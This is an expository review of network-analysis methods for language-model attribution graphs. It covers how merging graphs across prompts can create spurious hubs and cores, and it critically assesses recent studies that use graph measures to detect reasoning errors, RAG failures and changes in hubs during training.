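The analyst should compare the overlap between hub lists with the overlap expected by chance. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, so two random lists of eight would share 0.4 nodes on average. But if the hubs always come from the 12 MLP layers, two random lists of eight drawn from those layers would share 5.3. An overlap of five would then be no evidence that particular layers are stable hubs, so the analyst should also compare MLP layers only with other MLP layers, and heads only with other heads.

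A feature can drop out of an attribution graph's hub list because it was inactive on the prompt, because pruning removed it, or because it stayed in the graph with fewer connections. Only the last is a change in the feature's place in the network, so the analyst should count the three cases separately.

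## What does merging graphs do to hubs and cores?

Merging the graphs of many prompts can make an ordinary node the top hub, erase a real hub, or produce a dense core that no single prompt's graph contains. The outcome depends on how the analyst matches nodes across prompts and combines edges. For most questions about hubs, measuring each prompt's graph separately and then summarising the results is safer.

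Merging is useful because each attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace. The graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They suggest merging graphs from multiple prompts as future work. Most component graphs are already merged, because their scores are averages over many prompts.

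### Matching the nodes

Attention heads and MLP layers are easy to match across graphs because the same heads and layers exist on every prompt. Transcoder features are also the same across prompts, but most are inactive on any given prompt and therefore missing from its graph.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how often features recur across prompts by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve. In a transcoder with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest transcoder, with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

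A larger transcoder reconstructs the model better, but it can split a hub into several features. Suppose the model has one mechanism for outputting "during", and a small transcoder represents it with one feature that has many edges across the twelve prompts. A large transcoder might represent it with eight features that have a few edges each. The merged graph would then have a hub only with the small transcoder.

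Token positions are harder to match than features. A city's name may take one token in one prompt and two in the next, which shifts every later position. An analyst can keep positions separate only if the prompts share a template and a length. Otherwise, the analyst can combine all the positions where a feature is active, but a feature that fires on five tokens then has the neighbours of all five nodes. This gives features for common words more neighbours, especially on long prompts.

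Error nodes have the opposite problem of matching too easily. Two prompts can have an error node at the same layer and position even if the transcoder missed different things there. Merging them would produce a node whose edges have only their location in common.

### Supernodes

One partial remedy is to group features with similar roles into supernodes and match those instead. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one node. They form these groups by hand, and none of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

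The edge from supernode S to supernode T is

edge(S→T) = Σ f(n) × [Σ A′(m→n)] / Σ f(n),

where n runs over the members of T and m over the members of S. A′ is the scaled edge weight between two features, and f(n) is the share of n's input that comes from outside T. The formula therefore gives less weight to members that mostly receive input from other members of their own group.

Suppose T has two members. The first gets 0.5 of its input from S and nothing from inside T, so its f is 1. The second gets 0.1 from S and 0.8 from the first member, so its f is 0.2. The edge from S to T is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.43, whereas a plain average would give 0.30.

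The formula averages over the target's members but sums over the source's, so a supernode's outgoing strength tends to grow with its size. In the acronym graph, the "say D_" supernode has six features and the "say _A" supernode has one, so a ranking by outgoing strength would partly reflect group size. Dividing each supernode's outgoing strength by its number of members would correct for this.

Supernodes can also introduce cycles. Suppose supernode P has features in layers 5 and 9, and supernode Q has one in layer 7. The layer-5 feature affects Q, and Q affects the layer-9 feature, so the grouped graph has edges in both directions between P and Q. The proof that a directed core is always empty no longer applies, and an analyst could find a core whose members seem to exchange information. The original graph has no cycles, so that core would be a product of the grouping.

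### Automatic grouping

Probe prompting automates the grouping by testing how each feature responds to other prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a later version of the method introduced in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt.
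2. A program records where each feature's activation peaks on these probes.
3. Fixed rules give the feature one of four roles: detecting one particular token, detecting a family of related tokens, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting a particular output.
4. Features with the same role and the same name, such as "Texas", form a supernode.

On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method placed 458 of 1,182 features from Gemma-2-2B in eight supernodes. The other 61% stayed ungrouped, so an analyst has to either drop them or keep them as single nodes. Dropping them removes every edge between a supernode and an ungrouped feature.

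Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for Texas. This changed the model's answer to "Austin" for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when the Texas features came from a human-made grouping and none with random features. The success rate was 72.8% across all pairs of states, but only 18.9% on a task about painters. These rates count the best of several combinations of supernodes for each pair, at a tuned intervention strength, so a single fixed intervention would do worse. The tests show that many of the groups affect the answer as expected, but they do not test the edges between groups, which a network analyst would measure.

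A simpler method is to give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form the groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used this method on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as Texas in going from Dallas to Austin. It found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. The method ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, so it can create cycles.

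The grouped graphs are also very small. On 15 reference graphs, Patel and colleagues grouped an average of 27 features into 7.1 supernodes when they used only the 50 most influential features, and 208 features into 8.3 supernodes when they used all of them. A graph with eight nodes has at most 28 connected pairs, and with 26 features in each group, nearly every pair will probably have some edge between them. A k-core or modularity analysis would then find little structure.

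Groups made for one prompt may not match groups made for another. Patel and colleagues vary how finely they group features depending on the prompt, so features for several Southern states might form one supernode on the Dallas prompt and separate ones on other prompts. The name of the intermediate step also changes, from "Texas" on one prompt to "Ohio" on the next. Birardi and Paulo solve this for their swaps by labelling supernodes as the input, the intermediate step or the answer. An analyst could merge graphs by matching these labels, provided that all the prompts contain the same kind of question.

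Analysts should not group nodes by the property they plan to measure. Patel and colleagues mention another method, ADAG, that clusters neurons by their attribution profiles. If nodes are grouped because they have similar connections, finding that their connections are similar is unsurprising.

### A different top hub under each rule

Even when all the nodes match, the rule for combining graphs can determine which node is the hub. Suppose an analyst has graphs for three prompts. Node X has two neighbours on each prompt, and none of them repeat across prompts. Node Y has the same four neighbours on every prompt.

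| Rule | X | Y | Top hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union: keep an edge that appears on any prompt | 6 | 4 | X |
| Intersection: keep an edge that appears on every prompt | 0 | 4 | Y |
| Mean of the per-prompt degrees | 2 | 4 | Y |

Taking the union of graphs from several prompts can change which node is the top hub. Suppose node Y connects to the same four neighbours on every prompt, while node X connects to two new neighbours each time. Y has twice as many connections as X on every prompt, but X would be the top hub of the union if there were more than two prompts. With two prompts, they would tie at 4. With 100, X would have a degree of 200, while Y would still have 4.

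X may still be interesting. A part of a language model that connects to different neighbours on different prompts could be similar to what neuroscientists call a "flexible hub", a brain region whose connections change from task to task. But its degree in the union depends on both how many connections it has at once and how often they change. An analyst can separate these by reporting both the mean degree per prompt and the number of distinct neighbours.

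Averaging scores over mixed prompts can blend edges in a similar way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes circuits found on datasets that mix two tasks. Between 88% and 99% of each mixed circuit's edges belonged to at least one of the two tasks' own circuits, and every mixed circuit included some edges from each task that were missing from the other task's circuit. A hub in a mixed circuit could therefore get half its edges from each task without being a hub in either task's own circuit.

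### Hubs and cores that no prompt has

The union of component graphs grows denser with every prompt, because their nodes are fixed. GPT-2 small has 11,611 possible connected pairs. Suppose each of ten prompts gives a circuit with 1,000 of them. The union has a density of 8.6% if the ten circuits are identical and about 59% if they are unrelated. Real circuits would fall in between, so the density of the union mainly reflects the number of prompts and how much their circuits overlap.

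Attribution graphs behave differently because each prompt also adds new nodes. The overall density can fall while the few features that recur keep gaining neighbours. For example, ten random graphs might each have 100 nodes and a density of 0.2, with 20 nodes that appear in all ten graphs and 80 that are new each time. Within each graph, a node has about 20 neighbours on average.

In the union, a recurring node has about 177 neighbours and every other node still has about 20. The density among the recurring nodes is about 0.89, compared with 0.03 for the whole graph. The recurring nodes look like strong hubs that form a rich club, although the original graphs were random. To guard against this, an analyst should randomise each prompt's graph separately, merge the random graphs by the same rule, and compare the result with the real merged graph. Randomising the merged graph directly would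 not show how much of its structure comes from the merging.

A union can also create a core out of sparse graphs. Suppose the first prompt's graph has edges A–B and C–D, the second has A–C and B–D, and the third has A–D and B–C. Each node has one neighbour in each graph, but in the union it is connected to the other three, so the four nodes form a 3-core.

Dense graphs have an outsized effect on a union. *CircuitTree* (2026), which combines circuits for vowel sounds in a speech model, reports that a simple union of two circuits behaved like the denser one. The imbalance also affects network measures. If the graphs for nine prompts have 100 edges each and the graph for a tenth has 2,000, at least 69% of the union's edges come from the tenth, so the merged graph's hubs would mostly be the hubs of that one graph.

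An intersection avoids these problems but can leave the graph disconnected. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) intersected separately discovered circuits for indirect object identification and therefore had to filter the result. The filter keeps only edges that lie on a path from the input to the output. If there are none, the intersection contains no valid circuit. Before the filter, a node could have a high degree and still affect nothing. An intersection also tends to shrink with every added prompt, so an empty core may only mean that the analyst used many prompts.

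Averaging edge weights across prompts favours features that are often active. A feature with a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten, and zero on the others, averages 1, so it ranks below a feature with a strength of 2 on every prompt. If the analyst averages only over the prompts on which each feature is active, the averages are 10 and 2, and the order reverses. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, as in component graphs, so a hub whose edges change sign between prompts may disappear from the averaged graph.

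Union and average graphs can both contain paths that don't exist in any single prompt's graph. Suppose that on the first prompt, P supplies all of Q's input, but Q has no effect on the output. On the second prompt, Q supplies all of the output node's input, but gets its own input from another node. P has no influence on the output on either prompt. In the average graph, P supplies half of Q's input and Q supplies half of the output node's, which gives P an influence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This can distort betweenness, path centrality and the waist, which all depend on complete paths.

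### Global weights as averages

A graph can also combine prompts without merging attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues start from the part of the virtual weight that is the same on every prompt, which they call V. V is the dot product of the target feature's encoder with the sum of the source feature's decoders for the layers in between.

A graph made from V alone would be a poor basis for finding hubs. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They examined a sample of connections over about 150 million tokens and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that never fired on the same token.

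They correct for this with two averages. For a source i and a target j with activations a(i) and a(j), the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = E[1(a(j) > 0) × a(i)] × V,

where E is the average over the data and 1(a(j) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = E[a(j) × a(i)] / E[a(j)] × V.

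Suppose V is 0.5 and the sample has 1,000 tokens. The source and target are active together on 10 of them, with activations of 4 and 2. The target is also active without the source on 10 other tokens, again with an activation of 2. On each shared token, the source contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the target. ERA is (10 × 4 / 1,000) × 0.5 = 0.02. TWERA is (0.08 / 0.04) × 0.5 = 1.

If all of this happened ten times as often, ERA would rise to 0.2 but TWERA would still be 1. ERA therefore gives more weight to features that are often active, as a plain average of graphs does. TWERA removes this advantage for targets but not for sources. A source that is active on every token is active whenever any of its targets is, so it keeps its full weight on every edge. Such sources would therefore still have an advantage in a ranking by outgoing TWERA.

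Ameisen and colleagues warn that TWERA depends heavily on which features are active together. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights have a high TWERA, so the measure does more than remove interference. Some hubs in a TWERA graph may just be features that fire alongside many others.

Averaging also represents inhibition poorly. If a source always switches its target off, the two are never active together, and both averages are zero however strong the connection is. In Haiku, features for known entities suppress features for "can't answer". A hub that mainly suppresses other features could have almost no outgoing strength in a graph built from these averages.

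Both averages also leave out connections through attention heads. Their edges link only features at the same token position, so a feature that broadcasts information to other tokens may not look like a hub.

Global weights were easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues restricted the features to one narrow domain. They used all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most edges in the resulting graph made sense. This suggests that merging works best across closely related prompts.

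### How brain researchers build group graphs

Researchers who map nerve-fibre connections face a similar choice when they combine scans from many people. They use the same regions for every brain, which solves the matching problem in advance. They then often keep a connection if it appears in at least a set share of people, such as half or three-quarters. This rule falls between a union and an intersection. In the example with X and Y, keeping edges that appear on at least two of the three prompts would give X a degree of 0 and Y a degree of 4.

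The rule is known to favour short connections. Scans trace short fibres more reliably than long ones, so the group graph can lose long connections that most people have. Some researchers therefore select connections separately within each range of lengths, so that the group graph has about as many long connections as a typical person's graph. For a language model, an analyst could group edges by the number of layers they span, or by the pair of layers they connect, and select edges within each group.

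The comparison with brains is limited because a group graph is meant to describe a typical brain, and a set of prompts may have no typical member. Suppose half the prompts use one sentence template, half use another, and the circuits for the two templates barely overlap. A cut-off of 75% would remove nearly everything, and a cut-off of 40% would keep both circuits. Neither graph would describe how the model handles any of the prompts.

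### Merge first or measure first

Brain researchers also compute measures for each person and then compare or average the results. Doing the same for each prompt ties every measurement to a graph the model actually produced and shows how much the results vary.

Strength is a sum of weights, so the mean of the per-prompt strengths equals the strength in the average graph, as long as the analyst takes absolute values first and counts missing edges as zero in both cases. For degree, betweenness, influence, the k-core and modularity, averaging the graphs before computing the measure can give quite different results from computing it on each graph and then averaging.

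Measuring first also removes much of the matching problem. The analyst doesn't need to match any nodes for measures of a whole graph, such as its modularity or the size of its waist. Measures of single nodes still require matching, and the analyst still has to keep a feature's absences separate from changes in its rank.

Differences in graph size remain a problem. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a LessWrong post, measured how often small connection patterns occur in each of 99 attribution graphs, then averaged the scores. The raw scores rose strongly with the number of edges (rank correlation 0.86), but after normalisation the correlation was −0.02. Without normalisation, a comparison between tasks might have mostly reflected differences in graph size.

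A useful compromise is to merge only similar graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt, clusters the circuits into families by the edges they contain, and summarises each family with a representative circuit. An analyst could measure hubs in each representative and check them against the family's individual graphs. Clustering would keep two sentence templates apart even if nobody had labelled them.

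Combining prompts is still necessary to study features that are missing from a graph because something suppressed them. To study the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. An analyst can likewise take the union of the two node lists, add the inactive features to each prompt's graph, and still measure the two graphs separately.

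## What have network measurements found?

Network measures of causal graphs can help predict when a language model has made a mistake, but nobody seems to have shown that such a graph has a hub or core beyond what the analysis itself would produce. The main studies date from 2025 and 2026. Two compare graphs for right and wrong answers, one merges graphs to look for hubs, and one follows hubs through a model's training.

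### Right and wrong reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attribution graph reveals that a model has just made a reasoning error. The researchers used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with per-layer transcoders for its MLPs. The model worked step by step through arithmetic expressions, Boolean (true-or-false) expressions and school-level word problems from GSM8K, and the researchers built one graph at the last token of each step.

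They pruned each graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then summarised it with three groups of numbers:

- **Global statistics:** node counts, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions.
- **Node statistics:** influence scores, including those of error nodes, the sizes of feature activations, and the number of active features in each layer.
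- **Topological measures:** density, edge weights, degree, betweenness, path lengths, and the number of disconnected pieces.

A classifier then learned to label steps as right or wrong from these numbers. The table gives its AUROC, the chance (in percent) that it rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best other method |
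|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graph classifier scored highest on every task, though the methods it was compared with were fairly weak. The best of them were simple scores computed from the model's output, without training on labelled errors. The two probes that Zhao and colleagues trained (small classifiers that use the model's activations) scored only 53 to 56, barely above chance.

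Errors are so rare that even a classifier with a high AUROC raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the graph classifier has to flag 37% of the correct ones too. In 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 real errors and 3,660 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool rather than a practical checker, partly because it takes so much compute.

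### How much the topological measures add

The topological measures contributed least to the arithmetic result. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the global statistics lowered it to 89.6 and removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3. The test set contained only about 370 wrong arithmetic steps, so some of the 1.6-point loss could be noise.

The topological measures may still be useful on their own, because the groups overlap. Mean degree, for example, depends on the number of nodes, which is one of the global statistics. Zhao and colleagues put influence with the node statistics, but it is also a centrality measure. So the experiment probably understates what network measures, broadly defined, contribute, but it gives little support to claims about degree, betweenness or density in particular.

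The node statistics include the influence of error nodes, which raises a different problem. The paper describes error nodes as the model's "direct pass-through states", but in graphs from *circuit-tracer*, the program it uses, they represent what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. If the transcoders do worse on the unusual text that accompanies some of the model's mistakes, the classifier could be detecting the transcoders' failures as well as the model's.

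What the classifier learned on one task was often useless on another:

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| Boolean | 69.6 | 75.9 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| All three | 90.5 | 65.2 | 70.6 |

Two of these scores are below 50, which suggests that some patterns typical of errors in one task are typical of correct steps in another. The results are evidence against a general rule such as "wrong steps have weaker hubs". They are compatible with each task having its own pattern, since a classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and slightly better on GSM8K.

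Zhao and colleagues also plotted the graphs' measurements in two dimensions. The wrong steps fell inside the region occupied by right ones, and part of that region, which they call a "zone of computational integrity", contained no wrong steps. But the difference in sample size could explain this pattern. Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 14 to 1 even on GSM8K, and a small sample usually covers a smaller region than a large one from the same distribution. They would have to compare equal numbers of right and wrong steps to rule this out.

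The paper's causal evidence comes from two corrected mistakes. In one, the model multiplied 7 by 14 when it should first have added them. Zhao and colleagues set an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer to zero, and the model then added correctly. In the other, strengthening a multiplication feature fixed a misread minus sign. Neither case is evidence about hubs. Zhao and colleagues noticed the first feature because of its high activation, and the outgoing edges of a last-layer feature can lead only to output nodes, not to other features.

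### Text length as an alternative explanation

Zhao and colleagues didn't control for the length of a step or of the text before it, and length could explain part of their result. Their transcoders allow up to 128 active features per layer and token, or 4,096 per token across the model's 32 layers. A step that ends at token 200 can therefore have twice as many active features as one that ends at token 100. The total number of active features is one of the classifier's inputs and one of the five measures the researchers chose to illustrate how right and wrong steps differ.

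The limit on graph size should reduce this problem for the topological measures. Each graph starts with at most 4,096 feature nodes, so most graphs probably have about the same number before pruning. However, the limit can also exclude more than 99% of the active features from a graph at token 200 before the 80% threshold applies.

Text length probably differs between right and wrong steps. The model solved 94.8% of the arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten, which take more text to state and solve. Zhao and colleagues also discarded every step after the first error, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct. The wrong step in a flawed solution is therefore always the last one in the data, so text length alone would be enough to distinguish it from the other steps of that solution, though not from steps of other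 solutions.

The classifier kept its lead when the researchers looked separately at problems with five, seven and ten operators. The number of operators therefore can't explain the whole result, but a step's position within the solution still could.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues built each graph one step early, at the last token before the step began. On GSM8K, these early graphs predicted errors as well as the later ones did (AUROC 70.3 and 70.2). Their signal can't come only from the faulty calculation, because the model hadn't written it yet. It might reflect a difficult problem, a long text, or a bad plan the model had already formed. On arithmetic, the AUROC rose from 86.0 to 92.5 once the step was complete, so the step itself seems to add some signal.

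The GSM8K labels create another shortcut. A second language model labelled the steps, with instructions to count introductory phrases, such as "Let's solve this step by step", as correct. A classifier can therefore improve its score by distinguishing introductions from calculations. A baseline that used only text length and step number would show how much these shortcuts matter.

Some other choices mattered less. Training the transcoders further on chat data changed the AUROC by no more than two points on any task, and a simple linear classifier did about as well as the main one. The paper gives no results for other pruning thresholds or for cross-layer transcoders.

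### Answers based on retrieved documents

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions using documents from a search system. It uses 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct from each of three datasets, in which most questions require facts from several passages. It builds attribution graphs from transcoder features, then combines the features at each token so that each node is a token.

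In all three datasets, the graphs of right answers had higher maximum path length, average degree and density, and fewer groups of three unconnected nodes, than the graphs of wrong answers. Their highest PageRank was lower, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a sign that wrong answers rely too much on a single hub. They found similar differences in a second model, Qwen-3 8B.

A single difference in density could produce three of these findings. Average degree equals density multiplied by twice the number of other nodes, so the two rise together in graphs of similar size. Density also affects how groups of three nodes are connected. If edges are placed at random and the share of connected pairs rises from 20% to 25%, the share of groups with no edges falls from 51% to 42%.

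The PageRank result doesn't establish that wrong answers have stronger hubs. A graph's PageRank scores add up to 1, so the highest score tends to be lower in a larger graph. In an acyclic graph, the node with the highest score is usually the output or close to it. Guo and colleagues report neither the sizes of the graphs nor a pruning threshold, and they don't control for answer length. If right answers tend to be longer, they could have a lower maximum PageRank for that reason alone.

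They also interpret another measure inconsistently. They define a "branch" as two nodes that both point to a third, which means that information is coming together, but they describe the higher rate of branches in correct answers as information spreading out to several later nodes.

Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect wrong answers from the graphs. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than that achieved by asking the model whether its own answer was right. This baseline is weaker than the set of methods Zhao and colleagues used. The detector also received token types and edge weights, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the network measures helped.

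Their last experiment did improve the model's answers. They strengthened attention among the question's tokens in early layers, weakened early attention to the retrieved text, and strengthened the link between the question and the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with mixed relevant and irrelevant passages. This supports their view that the model makes too little use of the question when it answers wrongly, but they chose the changes by token type, not by finding hubs.

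### Full stops as hubs

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, looked for hubs in merged graphs. They traced the features behind each token of a model's answer and converted the result into a graph whose nodes are pairs of a token and a layer, such as "So" at layer 20. They merged the graphs for many questions by taking their union and adding up the edge weights. They did this for five models of up to 8 billion parameters, on six datasets covering mathematics, logic and science.

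The nodes with the highest in-degree were mostly for spaces, full stops and the word "the". These tokens ranked near the top in every model, both before and after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues suggest that such nodes gather information from many sources.

Merging the questions' graphs could make full stops hubs even if these tokens have no special role, because every full stop in every answer adds neighbours to the same node at a given layer. The agreement between models is also unsurprising, because full stops are common in any model's answers. Measuring in-degree in each question's graph would show whether full stops are hubs before merging.

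In-degree also varied with the task. On a logic dataset, for instance, full stops ranked above commas. The model may use punctuation differently in logical arguments, but the ranking could also reflect how often each mark appears in the text.

Dai and colleagues report that disturbing structurally important nodes changes the model's reasoning. This makes it more likely that these nodes matter, but nodes for common tokens might matter regardless of their position in the network. A fair comparison would require disturbing less structurally important nodes for equally common tokens.

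### Hubs during training

*Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics* (Rocchetti, 2025) followed hubs through the training of Pythia-14M, a very small model with six layers and four attention heads per layer. It used 143 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and one prompt, the opening of a Harry Potter novel, which ends with "The Durs". The model has to complete the name "Dursley", which appears earlier in the text.

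Rocchetti tested for an edge between two components by setting the earlier one's output to zero and comparing the later one's output with its normal output. If the cosine similarity S between these two outputs was below a threshold τ, Rocchetti added an edge with weight 1 − S. Rocchetti tried six thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, where a higher threshold keeps more edges, but identified hubs only at 0.7. Hubs were the components whose scores were in the top 5% at that checkpoint.

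| Measure | Main hubs | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing strength | Token embedding, first MLP layer | Stable after about 10,000 steps |
| Incoming strength | Various heads and later MLP layers | Changed repeatedly, with heads in layer 3 rising after about 80,000 steps |
| Betweenness | MLP layers 1 to 3 (counting from 0), attention in layer 2 | Partly stable, with other hubs replaced after about 100,000 steps |

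The stable outgoing hubs are the study's most interesting result, but their position in the model partly explains them. The token embedding comes before all 30 heads and MLP layers, a component in the first layer before 25 of them, and a component in the last layer before none. Setting the embedding to zero also removes the information about which tokens the model is processing, so it should affect nearly every component.

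The first MLP layer ranked above individual heads in the same layer. Position can't explain this, because those heads have just as many later components to affect. The MLP layer may have a special role on this prompt, or it may add a larger vector to the residual stream than any one head. Rocchetti doesn't compare the hubs with random graphs, so we can't tell these explanations apart from this study.

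The betweenness result is harder to interpret because the edges are total effects. Betweenness almost disappears if the graph keeps every edge, as with node E in the eight-node drawing, so these scores depend on which edges the threshold removed.

Defining hubs as the top 5% of components also means that about 5% of components will be hubs whatever the graph's shape, unless many are tied. The existence of hubs is therefore not a finding, though which components are hubs can be informative, especially if they stay the same across checkpoints.

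Rocchetti describes three phases of training. In about the first 20,000 steps, the numbers of nodes and edges grew quickly while the model's score for the right token rose steeply. The number of nodes then began to fall. Between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps, both numbers fell, after which the score improved gradually. Rocchetti suggests that the model may be discarding unnecessary connections as it learns, but with only one training run and one prompt, the pattern might also be a coincidence. Rocchetti acknowledges that results could differ with other prompts, other tasks, larger models or other ways of removing a component.

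### Better controls in other kinds of graph

Some studies of graphs with other kinds of edges have controls that the causal studies lack. Wang calculated how strong each connection in a graph made from weights would be if the two components it joins were oriented at random. Between 70% and 89% of the pairs of heads differed clearly from this chance level, some with stronger connections and others with weaker ones.

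One community of attention heads in Wang's graph contained all five known induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and two of the three heads known to copy the right name in indirect object identification. Wang built the graph without choosing a task, so this overlap is good evidence that the communities reflect real functions. But the chance level applies to single connections, so it doesn't test the communities as a whole.

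*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) estimates each neuron's causal contribution on each prompt, then links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. An edge therefore means only that two neurons contribute together, so a hub need not affect any of its neighbours. The paper searches for communities at several levels of detail and tests them by switching off their neurons on new prompts, which guards against communities that merely fit the original data.

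Two other studies use correlated activity among attention heads. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) examines whether small-world structure is associated with better reasoning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the heads that combine information most strongly are concentrated in the middle layers. Both studies measure functional connectivity, which can suggest where to look for a causal hub but can't establish that one exists.

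### No hub or core has passed every test

No study described here shows a hub or core that is more pronounced than a suitable null model predicts and also holds across thresholds and prompts. The table compares the three causal studies that measured graphs without merging them across prompts.

| Choice | Zhao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Rocchetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features, tokens, error nodes, outputs | Tokens | Heads, MLP layers, embedding |
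| Edges | Direct effects | Feature effects summed by pair of tokens | Total effects |
| Threshold | About 80% of influence | Not stated | Six values, but hubs named at one |
| Error nodes | Included, with their influence measured | Not mentioned | Not needed |
| Data | About 290,000 steps from three tasks | 3,000 answers from three datasets | One prompt at 143 checkpoints |
| Null model | None | None | None |

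The lack of null models matters most for Rocchetti, who identifies particular components as hubs. It matters less for studies that compare graphs of right and wrong answers, since both sets go through the same pruning. Those studies need a control for text length more than they need a null model.

The large datasets also don't show that particular hubs recur. Zhao and colleagues gave their classifier the highest degree and betweenness in each graph, but didn't report which nodes had them. Two graphs could have the same maximum degree even if the node with that degree represented a different feature in each. Guo and colleagues likewise compared the highest PageRank without identifying which node had it.

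The evidence for a core is even weaker, because none of these three studies measured a k-core or a rich club. Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled steps, transcoders and code, so without training new transcoders, other researchers could look for both structures in the same graphs and check whether the same features keep appearing as hubs.
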